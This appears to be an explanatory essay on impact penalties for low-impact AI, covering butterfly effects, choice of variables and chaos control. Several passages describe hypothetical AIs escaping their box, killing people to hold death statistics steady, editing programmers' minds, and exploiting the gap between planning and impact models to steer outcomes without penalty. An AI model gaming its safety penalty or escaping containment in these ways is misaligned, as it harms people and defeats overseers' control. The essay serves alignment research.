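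Some disturbances never grow. Park notes that a set of points that differ only in y shrinks under the baker's map. A change to the third digit of y, for example, leaves the grid at step 8 without ever having reached x. The flap of a real butterfly's wings could die out too. *Butterfly effects*, a letter in Physics Today, argues that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules dominates at such a small scale. Park assumes that the flap does grow, and supports this with a simulation of Lorenz's three-variable model of convection, in which a line of starting points that differ in only one variable spreads over the whole range of long-run states. This disagreement doesn't matter for a penalty on probabilities, because the chance of a tornado stays the same whether the disturbance dies out or spreads everywhere.

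### The sneeze and the Florida hurricane

Christiano devised the parity model during an argument with Yudkowsky, who had objected to Armstrong's post because an AI with a huge penalty on changing the world has a reason to control it. Yudkowsky expected such an AI to deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects and force the world back towards the cells it would have occupied without the AI.

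Christiano replied that the AI can always do nothing. If its task score lies between 0 and 1, it will never choose a plan whose penalty is more than 1 above the penalty for doing nothing. The designers therefore need a measure that reliably puts massive nanotechnology above that threshold and some useful plan below it. Yudkowsky answered that the butterfly effect would spread even from a sealed and sterilized box, since a few transistors firing differently are enough to start it. Christiano said this overlooked the AI's beliefs. Shuffling electrons one way or another may have enormous effects, but it hardly changes the probability the AI gives to any particular statement about the world.

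Yudkowsky then told a story about an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. A researcher asks it whether a Turing machine, an idealized computer program, ever halts. The oracle answers "yes", and seeing the answer makes the researcher sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realizes this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most closely resembles a hurricane.

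The story works only if the oracle can foresee that the sneeze will prevent the hurricane. Christiano used the parity model to argue that it can't. Many other inputs are uncertain, so the hurricane is about as likely with the sneeze as without it, and the oracle has nothing to offset. In wedrifid's view, this confused ignorance with physics. In the story, the laws of physics produce a hurricane without the sneeze and none with it, and the "background probability" of a hurricane exists only in the mind of someone who doesn't know what will happen.

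wedrifid also supplied a version that needs no weather. The researchers have built the Turing machine so that it halts only if a certain theorem is true. The theorem is the key to a new piece of applied physics, which would lead to a new energy technology. The oracle knows enough about people and economies to foresee a few ways in which history could go from there. Answering "yes" will change the world, and refusing to answer might be worse, because it would tell the researchers how important the question was. The oracle has orders to minimize change, so it takes drastic action.

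Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid and said that a single predictable side effect is enough to defeat the scheme. He would have used the example of an answer that leads a researcher to break up with a partner, after which the oracle goes to great lengths to reunite them. Chaos does not hide effects like these. Suppose a "yes" raises the chance of the new technology within ten years from 5% to 30%. The total variation distance is then at least 0.25, whatever order the AI does its calculation in, and the AI has a reason to reduce it.

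Christiano defended the penalty by limiting it to the world outside a well-insulated box during the next hour. After thirty minutes the researchers destroy everything in the box except a register that holds the answer, and they read the register when the hour is over. The penalty therefore excludes any effect the answer then has on physics or on anyone's relationship. Yudkowsky asked whether this was more than an AI that cares only about the next hour, produces a few bits of output and is then blown up. Christiano agreed that it only formalized "stay in the box". He had wanted only to show that butterfly effects from moving electrons are no reason to reject such a design, and he doubted that Armstrong could find a measure that also let an AI do useful work.

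Christiano's argument about chaos holds if the penalty uses the AI's beliefs and those beliefs are as uncertain as the parity model requires. Yudkowsky and wedrifid showed that the penalty still isn't safe, because an AI may go to great lengths to undo the consequences it can foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein later handled the Turing machine another way. They exempt the AI's message from the penalty, and the theorem has the same consequences whether the "yes" comes from an AI or from chance.

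### Whose probabilities

wedrifid and Christiano disagreed partly about where a probability comes from. Philosophers have a similar disagreement about the butterfly. Barry Loewer has written that the chance of a Caribbean storm can depend on whether a butterfly near the African coast flaps its wings. Park replies that this gets the mathematics of chaos wrong. The flap can change whether a storm happens, but it leaves the probability of the storm where it was.

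Park fixes the exact state k of everything except the butterfly. Very many microstates of the butterfly count as a flap, and very many count as no flap. Each of them leads, a month later, either to a tornado in Texas or to none. Chaos scatters those that lead to a tornado so finely among the rest that they make up about the same share of both groups:

P(tornado | flap, k) ≈ P(tornado | no flap, k) ≈ P(tornado)

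Suppose the butterfly flapped and a tornado occurred. Without the flap, there would very probably have been no tornado, because removing the flap is like rolling the dice again, and a tornado at a given place and time is rare. If its probability is 1 in 10,000, the new roll gives no tornado 99.99% of the time. On Park's account, wedrifid was therefore right that the hurricane depended on the sneeze, and Christiano was right that the sneeze did not change the hurricane's probability.

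Park compares the flap with a sneeze in London just before the tornado touches down in Texas. The sneeze doesn't change the tornado's probability either, but for a different reason, since the tornado happens with or without it. An AI that averages first gives both events a score of about zero. One that subtracts first gives the sneeze zero and the flap more than zero, which reflects a real difference, because whether the tornado happens can depend on the flap but not on the sneeze. This difference is useless for control, however. Park argues that nobody can choose a flap precisely enough, or know enough about the rest of the air, to make a distant tornado more or less likely. A penalty meant to stop an agent from steering the world can therefore ignore influence that the agent can't use to steer it.

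Park's probabilities depend on a weighted group of microstates as well as on the laws of physics. If the world is deterministic, a single exact microstate gives the tornado a probability of either 0 or 1, so values in between require a group, such as all the microstates that count as a flap. Park relies on Henri Poincaré's idea that almost any weighting of the group gives the same answer, as long as it doesn't vary too sharply between neighbouring states. Observers with quite different vague beliefs should therefore agree on the tornado's probability, although an observer who knew the exact microstate would be certain whether the tornado will happen.

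*A Butterfly's View of Probability* tries to define probability using this sort of agreement. Frequentists define a probability by repeating an experiment, but nobody can repeat a presidential election. One could simulate the election many times, but frequentism doesn't specify which starting conditions to use, so the essay uses the butterfly effect to supply them. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that probability is "in the map", a feature of what someone knows, and that one can count the futures that seem possible without any chaos. The objection is sound for calculating R, because the formula works with whatever beliefs the AI has. Chaos helps explain why different observers would calculate roughly the same R for the same sneeze.

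A penalty on beliefs covers only the effects the AI foresees, so an AI with a poor model of banking could start a bank run and incur no penalty. It might even gain by keeping its model poor. Naiff and Goel set this possibility aside by assuming that the agent doesn't tamper with its own model to fool itself. Christiano admitted that such a penalty has huge problems, both in getting access to an AI's beliefs and in keeping the resulting system stable. Fewer of an AI's effects also cancel as it gets better at predicting chaotic systems.

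Objective probabilities avoid these difficulties only if the world contains real chance. In a deterministic world they are all 0 or 1, and every sneeze that changes the weather counts in full. Christiano thought that quantum events would provide the chance, while wedrifid thought they only made the outcome less certain and left the principle unchanged. The parity model favours Christiano, because one fair quantum coin among its million inputs makes the sneeze irrelevant even for an omniscient observer. But neither of them showed how much quantum chance affects an actual hurricane within a given number of days.

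One might hope for a compromise in which a limited AI estimates what a better-informed reasoner would say. Naiff and Goel restate Armstrong and Levinstein's undetectability test in this form:

E′[ P(g | a, b) − P(g | ∅, b) ]

Here g is a future event, a is the action, ∅ is doing nothing, and b is the background information. P is the ideal reasoner's probability, and E′ is the limited AI's average over what P might be. If the absolute value bars go inside the brackets, the AI takes the size of the difference before averaging. The butterfly effect then returns in full, because an ideal reasoner with perfect data about a deterministic world would be certain about every hurricane. If the bars go outside, the AI averages first, and consulting the ideal reasoner changes nothing, because a consistent AI's average of the ideal reasoner's probabilities is just the AI's own probability.

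## How the choice of variables decides which effects count

An agent that averages first ignores the effects it cannot foresee. For the effects it can foresee, the penalty depends on the variables that define the cells. The same plan can score 0 with one variable and 1 with another. In Filan's test case for this problem, an agent sends hurricanes at industrial countries without changing the number of hurricanes.

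### Merging and splitting cells

Merging cells can never raise the total variation distance between two distributions, and splitting cells can never lower it. The proof has two steps:

1. Any group of merged cells is also a group of the original cells, so a merger creates no new events and removes some old ones.
2. The distance is the largest gap in probability over all available events, and removing candidates cannot make the largest gap larger.

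Splitting is merging in reverse, so it cannot lower the distance.

One can also work out how much a merger hides. Suppose an agent changes the probability of one cell by c and of another by d, so that the merged cell changes by c + d. The distance is half the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so the merger lowers it by

½ (|c| + |d| − |c + d|)

Merging two cells leaves the distance unchanged if both gain probability or both lose it. If one gains and the other loses, merging them lowers the distance by the smaller of the two changes. For example, merging a cell that gains 0.3 with one that loses 0.1 lowers the distance by 0.1. Merging therefore hides only the probability shifted by the agent between the two cells.

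The rule is a special case of the data processing inequality, under which processing the data from two distributions cannot make them easier to distinguish (Luccioli 2025, *Information theory in Lean*). Coarse-graining is a simple kind of processing that keeps only the label of a world's cell. The Kullback–Leibler divergence also obeys the rule, but Armstrong and Levinstein's R does not, because adding irrelevant questions lowers it. The scores below are all total variation distances.

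The rule applies only when one coarse-graining refines another. The number of storms in a year and the number of deaths in a year don't refine each other, so either could give a plan the higher score. Recording both numbers refines each of them, so the distance is at least as large as with either alone.

### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

A coarse-graining can merge worlds that differ in something important, which makes the penalty too low and lets the agent do harm without being penalized. It can also separate worlds that differ only in unimportant ways, so that harmless acts are penalized too. In the extreme case, every act gets close to the maximum penalty, as happens when the measure uses exact states.

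The rule makes it hard to correct one error without risking the other. Adding a variable to catch a harmful plan can raise the scores of harmless plans and can never lower them, while removing a variable that penalizes harmless plans can lower the scores of harmful ones. A single list of variables can also produce both errors. Suppose it contains the air pressure at every weather station to ten decimal places and nothing about people. A door closing near a station would count as an effect, but two worlds with the same pressures would share a cell even if only one had a famine.

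A measure can separate outcomes needlessly even when its variables are macroscopic. Naiff and Goel retell a case of Armstrong's in which an AI realizes that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will cause significant deviations in the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If the measure is based on the amount of mass displaced, killing every human being is trivial by comparison, since the Earth outweighs all living people by more than ten trillion to one. Planetary orbits are clearly macroscopic, yet a penalty based on them would come almost entirely from changes that hardly anyone minds. The case assumes that the AI can estimate the deviations, which is doubtful because planetary orbits are chaotic over such long periods.

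### Hurricanes with a fixed total

Filan's "Chaotic Hurricanes" case in *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* again involves a system that has to cool a data centre. Almost anything the system does causes some hurricanes and prevents others, while the total number stays roughly the same. If it cools the data centre normally, the resulting hurricanes hit uninhabited land of little economic value. It could instead engulf industrial countries in hurricanes, leaving them unable to emit the greenhouse gases that warm the Earth and make the data centre harder to cool. Filan wants the system to cool the data centre normally.

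Suppose five hurricanes will form this year whatever the agent does. If it does nothing, four of them each have an independent 20% chance of reaching an industrial coast. The agent can forecast the fifth, which will hit the empty northern shore of an island. Normal cooling moves that hurricane to the equally empty southern shore. The attack steers all five onto industrial coasts. As in the earlier data-centre example, doing nothing is the baseline and has a task score of 0, normal cooling scores 0.9, and the attack scores 1.

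| Variable | Distance for normal cooling | Distance for the attack | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes per year | 0 | 0 | Attacks, for every μ |
| Hurricanes reaching industrial coasts | 0 | 1 | Cools normally if μ is above 0.1 |
| Exact place of every landfall | 1 | 1 | Attacks if μ is below 1, does nothing if μ is above 1 |

The yearly hurricane count is the same whether five hurricanes strike cities or empty beaches, so a measure based on it does not penalize the attack. A measure based on exact location treats the island's two empty shores as different outcomes, so it penalizes normal cooling as much as the attack. Only the middle variable produces the behaviour Filan wants.

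Even a relevant variable can be too coarse. Suppose the list records only whether any hurricane reached an industrial coast. Without the agent, the chance of at least one landfall there is already 59%, so the attack scores 0.41. A much milder plan, which doubles the risk from each of the four uncertain hurricanes to 40%, scores 0.28. Most of the gap between the two plans disappears because one landfall and five both count as "yes".

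Forecasters can predict the number of hurricanes better than where they will go. In *Early preparation essential to staying safe all season* (2026), the US weather agency NOAA predicted three to six Atlantic hurricanes for the season, with 70% confidence. It stressed that the outlook did not indicate where or when a storm might affect land, because short-term weather patterns determine that. An agent with no more foresight than this couldn't tell which shore of the island its cooling would expose. If the variable were the exact place of every landfall, normal cooling would then score about 0, and the measure would look well designed, with its fault appearing only once the agent could forecast landfalls.

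### Poison and unknown victims

A case in Yudkowsky's *Low impact* is a reason to use totals rather than variables that record who or what is affected, though the hurricane case might suggest the opposite. Yudkowsky considers a penalty that counts only foreseeable effects, so a planned lightning strike counts and an accidental hurricane does not. He worries that this confuses what the agent knows with what happens in the world, and asks whether it would be okay to release environmental poisons as long as the agent doesn't know who gets hurt.

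Suppose each resident of a city of a million people has a 1% chance of dying in a given year. About 10,000 die each year, and if the deaths are independent, the standard deviation is about 100. A factory run by the agent releases a poison that kills 1,000 more residents, and nobody can predict which ones.

For any named resident, the risk of death rises from 1% to 1.1%, so a variable that records whether this person dies gives a distance of 0.001. The total number of deaths rises by ten standard deviations, which gives a distance above 0.999. The agent is equally uncertain about who the victims will be in both calculations, so this uncertainty hides the harm only when the measure is applied to one resident at a time, for example by scoring each variable separately and taking the largest change. Adding the city's total deaths to that measure's variables would fix this.

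A complete record of who died determines how many died, so it refines the total. By the rule about splitting cells, the distance over the whole record, taken jointly, must also be above 0.999.

A total can also cover too many people. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. Even if these deaths were all independent, the standard deviation of the total would be about 7,700, and another 1,000 deaths would give a distance of only about 0.05. Epidemics and wars make the actual total vary far more than that, so the poison's effect on it would be practically undetectable. This total merges worlds where 1,000 people died of poison in one city with worlds where a slightly worse winter killed 1,000 people across a continent.

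So the total is a good variable for the poison, if it covers only the city, but not for the hurricanes. The two useful variables both track harm to people. It is harder to say whether one can pick out such variables without relying on human values.

### A breakfast that decides an election

The right answer is less clear in a case from Armstrong and Levinstein. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He eats apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein say the AI's impact should still count as low, because all sorts of minor effects could have swung an election this close.

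In Filan's version, the voter is called Charlie. Without the AI, Charlie would eat apricots and Alice would win. Charlie would prefer biscuits, an ordinary thing for a cook to serve, but would vote for Bob after eating them. On Filan's reading, Armstrong and Levinstein want the AI to make biscuits. Filan is less sure, because an agent allowed to settle one close call could settle many, and so apply an undesirably large amount of selection pressure to important features of the world. Filan adds that existing methods typically make the AI serve apricots.

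Part of the disagreement is about what the AI can predict. In both versions, the variable "who wins" separates the two outcomes. If the AI can't predict how breakfast affects the vote, Alice's chance of winning is the same with either meal, and the distance is 0. If the AI knows that apricots elect Alice and biscuits elect Bob, the distance is 1. Armstrong and Levinstein stipulate that the voter is unpredictable, and in that case their formula agrees with their verdict. But the reason they give for the verdict is that the election was fragile, which is still true when the AI can predict the result. For Charlie, their reason still favours biscuits, even though their penalty favours apricots if the list includes the winner.

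Filan's worry about many close calls is easy to quantify. Suppose an agent faces 10,000 independent decisions in a year and raises the probability that each one goes its way from 50% to 51%. The distance for any single decision is 0.01, which seems no worse than the effect of a breakfast. But the number of decisions that go the agent's way averages 5,000 without its influence and about 5,100 with it. The standard deviation is about 50 in both cases, so the distance for this variable is 0.68.

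As with the poison, the effect on each item is slight but the total is large. Cities already publish their number of deaths, but the designers would have to construct a count of the close decisions that favoured the AI's goal, which requires knowing which outcome of each decision favours it. Total variation over all 10,000 decisions jointly would detect the pattern without this knowledge, but like any long list of variables, it would also penalize many slight effects that served no purpose.

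Armstrong later suggested a stranger variant to Filan. The AI can cook a normal breakfast or a "mega-breakfast", which is more delicious and nutritious than any other and which only the AI can make. Charlie votes for Norman after a normal breakfast and for Meg after a mega-breakfast. Filan's instinct, with some uncertainty, is that the AI should cook the normal breakfast, and Filan takes this as evidence that apricots are the right choice in the original case. The inference isn't compelling, because any cook might have served Charlie biscuits. Bob could therefore have won by ordinary accident, but Charlie could not have eaten a mega-breakfast without the AI. Someone who accepts Armstrong and Levinstein's argument from fragility could allow the biscuits and still forbid the mega-breakfast.

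### Which children are born

A commuter who takes a different route to work delays a few other drivers. Some of them get home a little later, so one couple conceives a different child, as in Naiff and Goel's example of the lifted finger. After a few generations, the change of route has altered who is alive across much of the world.

Recording only the number of births would mostly remove this effect, since the change of route leaves that number about the same, but it would also merge worlds that differ in important ways. If an agent prevented every birth in one country and caused an equal number of extra births in another, the world total would not change, and the plan would score 0.

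The other option is to keep the variables that people use, as Filan suggested for the weather. Human concepts filter out the motion of molecules well, because people have no separate concepts for two arrangements of the air in a room. But people do distinguish one child from another, so a world where a couple has a different child in place of their daughter would count as a different world.

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna distinguished between effects that people cannot predict and outcomes that their concepts treat as the same. People's concepts separate a world in which one person exists from a world in which another exists instead. People ignore how their route to work affects future births because they cannot predict the effect. Adopting human variables therefore does not remove the butterfly effect from an impact measure.

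Suppose the variable is the sex of a child, and the usual route leads to the birth of a girl and the other route to a boy. An agent that knows only that boys and girls are about equally likely assigns each a probability of about one half on either route, so the distance is 0. For an agent that could trace the delays through the traffic to the moment of conception, the distance would be 1. Both agents use the same variable, so their scores differ only because of what they can predict.

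### Differences a measure can express and differences it can foresee

An impact measure thus depends on two choices, its variables and its model of the world. It penalizes a difference between worlds only if the variables can represent that difference and the model can predict it.

Naiff and Goel divide the problem in nearly the same way. Their impact measure problem is how to pick out the changes that matter, and their world model problem is that chaotic effects remain even after someone has picked those changes out. They find little work on world models in the low-impact literature, and consider the subject at least as important as the choice of a baseline or a measure.

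Better foresight pushes the penalty in the same direction as finer cells. Suppose that before acting, the agent learns a fact s that its action cannot affect, such as a more precise measurement of today's wind. Its old probabilities are averages of the probabilities it might have after learning s. Hence

TV before learning s ≤ average TV after learning s

As the agent learns more of such facts, a given plan's scores will, on average, either rise or not change, even if the list of variables stays the same. This happens for the same reason that averaging first gave lower scores than subtracting first.

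Armstrong and Levinstein see an advantage in an AI's limited foresight, because it helps to separate small, inadvertent effects from large, deliberate ones.

Learning can also change, in less orderly ways, which effects count as large. Naiff and Goel give the example of people who lose their religious faith. Private blasphemy once seemed very high-impact to them, but now seems low-impact. Something similar could happen to an AI whose new model of the world no longer contains the things its old measure tracked. Naiff and Goel want the AI's judgements of impact to stay correlated with human ones through such changes, but leave open how to achieve this.

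Krakovna suggested two ways to deal with births and similar butterfly effects. Designers could find a way to distinguish these effects from others and also include them in the baseline, so that they cancel out. Or they could have the agent estimate its impact with a model that is deliberately too weak to capture butterfly effects, as a person's model is. The agent would be less useful if it also had to plan with the weak model, and if butterfly effects are exempt from the penalty, a more capable agent might cause them on purpose.

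Designers could also restrict what the agent perceives, which limits the differences it can represent. If it cannot detect individual air molecules, all arrangements of the air look the same to it. Krakovna pointed out that people cannot always perceive what matters to them, such as a poisonous gas in a room, so an agent limited to human senses might miss it too.

The table applies both settings to the four cases.

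| Case | Variable | Can the variable express the difference? | Can the agent foresee it? | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes steered onto industrial coasts | Hurricanes per year | No | Yes | 0 |
| Hurricanes steered onto industrial coasts | Hurricanes reaching industrial coasts | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Poison that kills 1,000 unknown residents | Whether one named resident dies | Yes | Only as a slightly higher risk | 0.001 |
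| Poison that kills 1,000 unknown residents | Deaths in the city | Yes | Yes | Above 0.999 |
| Breakfast for an unpredictable voter | Who wins the election | Yes | No | 0 |
| Breakfast for a predictable voter | Who wins the election | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Different route to work | Number of births | No | No | About 0 |
| Different route to work | Which children are born | Yes | No | About 0, but 1 for an agent that could foresee it |

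## Acting through details the variables leave out

Under a coarse-grained impact measure, an agent can choose among the microstates in a cell without changing its penalty. This is harmless if the agent doesn't care which one it gets. Suppose a list of weather variables puts a million arrangements of tomorrow's storm clouds in the same cell, and in one of them lightning destroys a certain power station. An agent that stirs the air by accident has about a one-in-a-million chance of causing the strike. An agent that can pick the arrangement, and whose task would go better without the power station, causes the strike every time but gets the same penalty.

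As with exact states, equal penalties cancel, so the agent chooses by task score alone among plans that the variables do not distinguish. Tests with a careless agent would probably not reveal the danger, because the chance of seeing the lightning strike in a thousand trials is only about 0.1%.

### Causing butterfly effects on purpose

An agent that aims hurricanes at industrial countries without changing how many occur each year does harm that the listed variables don't record. Deliberate butterfly effects are a separate problem, because the harm they do can show up in those variables. Krakovna warned that exempting butterfly effects from the penalty makes it attractive for an agent to cause them. Her suggestion of measuring impact with a deliberately weak model creates such an exemption.

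In the baker's map, an agent could exploit details that its impact measure leaves out. Suppose the agent plans with a model that includes the first 50 binary digits of x, but measures its impact with a model that includes only the first 10 and treats the rest as coin tosses. The grid again keeps ten digits of each coordinate, so it has 1,024 columns. At step 34, digits 35 to 44 of the original x determine the point's column. The agent reads these ten digits and flips whichever ones it must to put the point in the column it wants, which moves the starting point by less than a ten-billionth of the square's width.

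The planning model predicts that the point will now certainly reach the chosen column and would otherwise have reached a different one, so the total variation distance at step 34 is 1. The impact model treats the flipped digits as random both before and after the flip, so the distance is 0 at every step, and the agent receives no impact penalty even though it has complete control over the column.

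Designers could close the gap by using the same model for planning and for measuring impact. If the model is strong, the agent is penalized for every butterfly effect it can foresee, including those it would rather avoid. If the model is weak, the agent can't exploit details the variables leave out, but it also plans badly.

Filan agreed with Krakovna's warning and proposed instead using transparency techniques, which try to work out what a system is computing. These might reveal that the system is deliberately optimizing a part of the world that its designers don't want it to care about, such as who is alive in the distant future. The inspection would flag a system that chose its route to work in order to select those people, but not one whose route changed who was born only as a side effect.

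This reply also covers choices within a cell, because the inspectors don't need a variable for every kind of harm. But Filan thought the method might require a better understanding of optimization and several philosophical advances on what it means for a thought to refer to something. For instance, the inspectors would have to recognize that some pattern in the system's calculations stands for people who don't exist yet. The method would also miss harm that the system causes without aiming at it.

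### Holding the measured variables still

In the cases so far, the penalty fails to stop the agent from doing something it already has a reason to do. A penalty can also create the reason, as it does for Yudkowsky's AI that uses nanotechnology to cancel its own butterfly effects. *Low impact* gives other examples.

In one example, an AI cures cancer and then acts to keep the Earth's annual death statistics constant. Suppose cancer causes 10 million of the world's 60 million deaths a year, and the variables include the total. The cure alone moves the total far outside its normal range, so the distance is close to 1 and U is about 1 − μ. If the AI also kills 10 million people by other means, the distance falls to about 0 and U rises to about 1. The penalty is the AI's only reason to kill them, and raising μ makes that reason stronger.

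Adding the number of deaths from each cause to the list would expose the killings. But the cure also changes the number of cancer deaths, so both plans would score close to 1, and for μ above 1 the AI would do nothing. Designers could exempt everything that follows from completing the task, but Yudkowsky shows that this allows too much. An AI that has to paint all cars pink might use self-replicating machines as paint, and their later spread would be exempt as a consequence of completing the task.

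An AI might also change its surroundings. It might edit its programmers' minds so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing after receiving its task. It might spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies close to its expected state. Or it might build a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather. The paint on the cars could build this system unnoticed during the first task. The system wouldn't undo the first task's effects on the weather, but it would lower the measured impact of every later task.

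The weather example depends on the order of calculation. An AI that subtracts before averaging gains by forcing the weather along the path it would have taken anyway. An AI that averages first has no reason to do this, because its unforeseeable effects already cancel. Controlling the weather would even increase its measured impact. In the example with 1,000 coastal towns, guaranteeing that the hurricane hits one particular town gives a total variation distance of 0.999. The cancer example holds in either order, because the AI can foresee that a cure will reduce total deaths.

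### Armstrong's chaotic variables

Armstrong answered Yudkowsky in the comments under the 2012 post. He proposed adding a great many chaotic quantities to the list and penalizing the largest deviation at any time:

R = max over t of d(t)

where d(t) is the distance between the two distributions at time t. With an average over time, an AI could seize control of the world, restore all the variables and wait for the average to fall. With a maximum, it can never lower the penalty for the moment when it seized control.

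The variables should react unpredictably to small disturbances but fairly predictably to large ones. Armstrong's examples include the amount of iron in the upper atmosphere, which a swarm of machines might change, and the Dow Jones average. An AI might foresee how news of its success would move the Dow Jones, but the index's volatility would be harder to predict. If the AI can foresee a large change in any of the variables, it expects a large penalty and, in Armstrong's view, does nothing.

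That makes the AI less useful as it gets better at forecasting, because it can foresee deviations caused by more and more harmless plans. One commenter also noted that, even if all goes well, the world will look very different in a hundred million years simply because people used the AI, and a maximum over all time would include that difference. The commenter suggested giving later times exponentially less weight, but that would also shrink the penalty for harm that happens late.

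The fallback of doing nothing must also have a low penalty. In the 2012 design it does, because the master AI can write an empty program, and the random event changes nothing by erasing it. In Armstrong and Levinstein's later design, the AI is already running when it decides to do nothing, so its hardware has already disturbed the air. If it could trace this disturbance through the chaotic variables, it would expect about the same penalty for every option, and the penalty would again cancel out when it compared them.

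The commenters also doubted that a long list would have no loopholes. One imagined someone three standard deviations more intelligent than the people who wrote the constraints looking for a way around them. The commenter guessed that each attempt would take a few days and have a 1% chance of success, so the loophole-seeker would succeed within a year. If the 1% guess is right and each attempt takes three days, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 70%. Armstrong replied that he didn't know what to expect. His main worry was that designers might not find enough suitable variables to cover all the ways an AI could misbehave.

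Another objection was that a program can't directly observe the iron in the atmosphere. It reads a sensor, and an AI could tamper with the sensor or with its own beliefs about the reading. Armstrong accepted that the method probably fails if the AI lacks a decent picture of the physical world. He thought iron and position were much easier to define than human values. That is plausible, but defining iron doesn't stop an AI from deceiving itself about how much there is.

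### Small pushes that control chaos

Physicists have studied deliberate steering of chaotic systems since well before these discussions. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, start from the fact that a chaotic system typically has infinitely many repeating paths open to it. All of them are unstable, so the system passes close to one, follows it briefly and drifts away. A controller can keep it there with small adjustments:

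1. Measure the system for a while, find some of its unstable repeating paths, and choose the most useful one.
2. Leave the system alone until it happens to come near that path.
3. Once per cycle, measure the distance from the path and adjust some setting of the system slightly, so that its own motion carries it back.

For example, suppose the distance from the path doubles in each cycle, and the controller can shift the system by at most 0.001 per cycle. Once the system comes within 0.0005 of the path, a single shift can cancel the doubled distance. If the system visits every part of an interval of length 1 equally often, the controller has to wait about 1,000 cycles for it to come that close.

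Weaker adjustments need a longer wait. Ott and colleagues derive the average waiting time τ for a largest permitted adjustment p:

τ ∝ p^(−γ), where γ = 1 + ln|λᵤ| / (2 ln(1/|λₛ|))

Here λᵤ is the factor by which distances grow per cycle in the unstable direction, and λₛ the factor by which they shrink in the stable one. The formula agreed well with tests on the Hénon map, a simple chaotic system with two variables. In that test γ was about 1.18, so an adjustment ten times weaker means a wait about fifteen times longer. With a little random noise, the system stays near the chosen path but occasionally breaks away, and with too much noise the method stops working.

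The method needs only measurements, not equations, so an agent given a weak model of the world might still find such a controller by experiment. It has also worked outside computer simulations. The 2015 review *Control Principles of Complex Networks* lists successes with a magnetoelastic ribbon, a diode circuit, a laser, a loop of convecting fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction.

However, the method only stabilizes behaviour that the system already shows occasionally, and the controller has to keep measuring and correcting. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) came closer to free steering by using small pushes to bring a chaotic system quickly to a chosen state, even with noise. But their procedure was for systems that a map with roughly one variable can describe, and the atmosphere has vastly more variables.

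### Turning ordinary hurricanes into Sandy

Hurricane Sandy hit the east coast of the United States in 2012 after an unusual turn to the west. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) asked whether small changes to the starting weather could make other hurricanes do the same. They wanted to produce examples of extreme storms for emergency planning and insurance, not to control the weather.

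They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with a learned component. It is differentiable, which means that a computer can work backwards from the forecast to find how each part of the starting state affects it. The search began with a reconstruction of the real weather a few days before the target time. In each of 1,000 rounds, it ran the forecast, calculated which changes to the starting temperatures, winds and pressures would bring the result closer to the target, and took a small step in that direction. In simplified form, it minimized

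J = (forecast − target)² + α · (average squared change to the starting state)

The target was extremely low pressure near where Sandy came ashore. An additional term suppressed short-lived noise. The formula resembles a penalized agent's, with one term for the task and another for the disturbance, but here the penalty applies to the size of the initial push rather than its consequences.

The table lists each storm's lowest central pressure in hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm. Sandy's minimum was 940 hPa.

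| Storm | Forecast length | Start, unaltered | Start, altered | End, unaltered | End, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona (2022) | 2 days | 987 | 979 | 976 | 919 |
| Lee (2023) | 3 days | 982 | 981 | 985 | 929 |
| Humberto (2019) | 4 days | 1000 | 1000 | 984 | 936 |
| Maria (2017) | 3 days | 987 | 987 | 989 | 930 |
| Gonzalo (2014) | 2 days | 965 | 961 | 986 | 922 |

All five altered storms made landfall near where Sandy did and were stronger than Sandy. The changes lowered the storms' starting pressure by at most 8 hPa, but their final pressure by 48 to 64 hPa. For Fiona, most of the effect came from changes outside the hurricane, especially changes to a trough in the jet stream that later merged with it.

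The penalty on the size of the push restrained the search only moderately. With no penalty, Fiona's final pressure fell to 896 hPa. With five times the standard penalty, the search still produced a storm about as strong as Sandy, and with ten times the standard penalty, the final pressure was 950 hPa.

Hakim and Agrawal also made 1,000 random changes to the starting temperatures before Fiona, with the same average size over part of the Atlantic as the change found by directed search. None produced anything like the altered storm. If each random change had more than about a 0.3% chance of producing it, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An agent that disturbed the air carelessly would therefore almost never cause this storm, while a directed search succeeded for every hurricane they tried. This is the clearest evidence that harmless results with a careless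 agent don't carry over to one that optimizes.

But the storms may be easier to find in this model than in the atmosphere. Its grid cells are about 300 kilometres wide, too wide to show a hurricane's core. The unaltered forecast ended with Fiona's pressure at 976 hPa, while the real storm's was about 930 to 935 hPa. Hakim and Agrawal suspect that the jet stream may look so important partly because the model resolves the hurricane poorly. Finer versions of the model produced almost the same storm from the altered start, with pressures of 927 and 929 hPa, but nobody had yet tested that start in a traditional high-resolution model.

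They also stress that their search doesn't show how probable such a storm is. The air in Fiona's altered trough was as cold as −22°C, at a height where the lowest temperature weather balloons had recorded over Wallops Island, Virginia, for that date was −21°C. So even a small change to the starting state can require weather that hardly ever occurs.

### From a model to the atmosphere

Finding the right change in a model is much easier than making it in the atmosphere. Hakim and Agrawal's search worked from an exactly known starting state and could alter the simulated air everywhere at once, without equipment. An agent outside the model needs equipment that can deliver the push and must know the real state of the air well enough to choose it.

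In *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) propose developing both, so that people could steer extreme weather away from where it would do the most damage. They tested control pushes in two toy models of the atmosphere. The pushes used less than 0.03% of the system's total energy in one model and, for most of the run, less than 2% in the other. They then used Aurora, an AI weather model, to simulate single pushes at two or three sites several days before three real events. In these simulations, Hurricane Sandy's track moved by about 322 kilometres, the 2021 Texas freeze became about 10°C milder, and an atmospheric river over California in 2022 carried about 5% less moisture.

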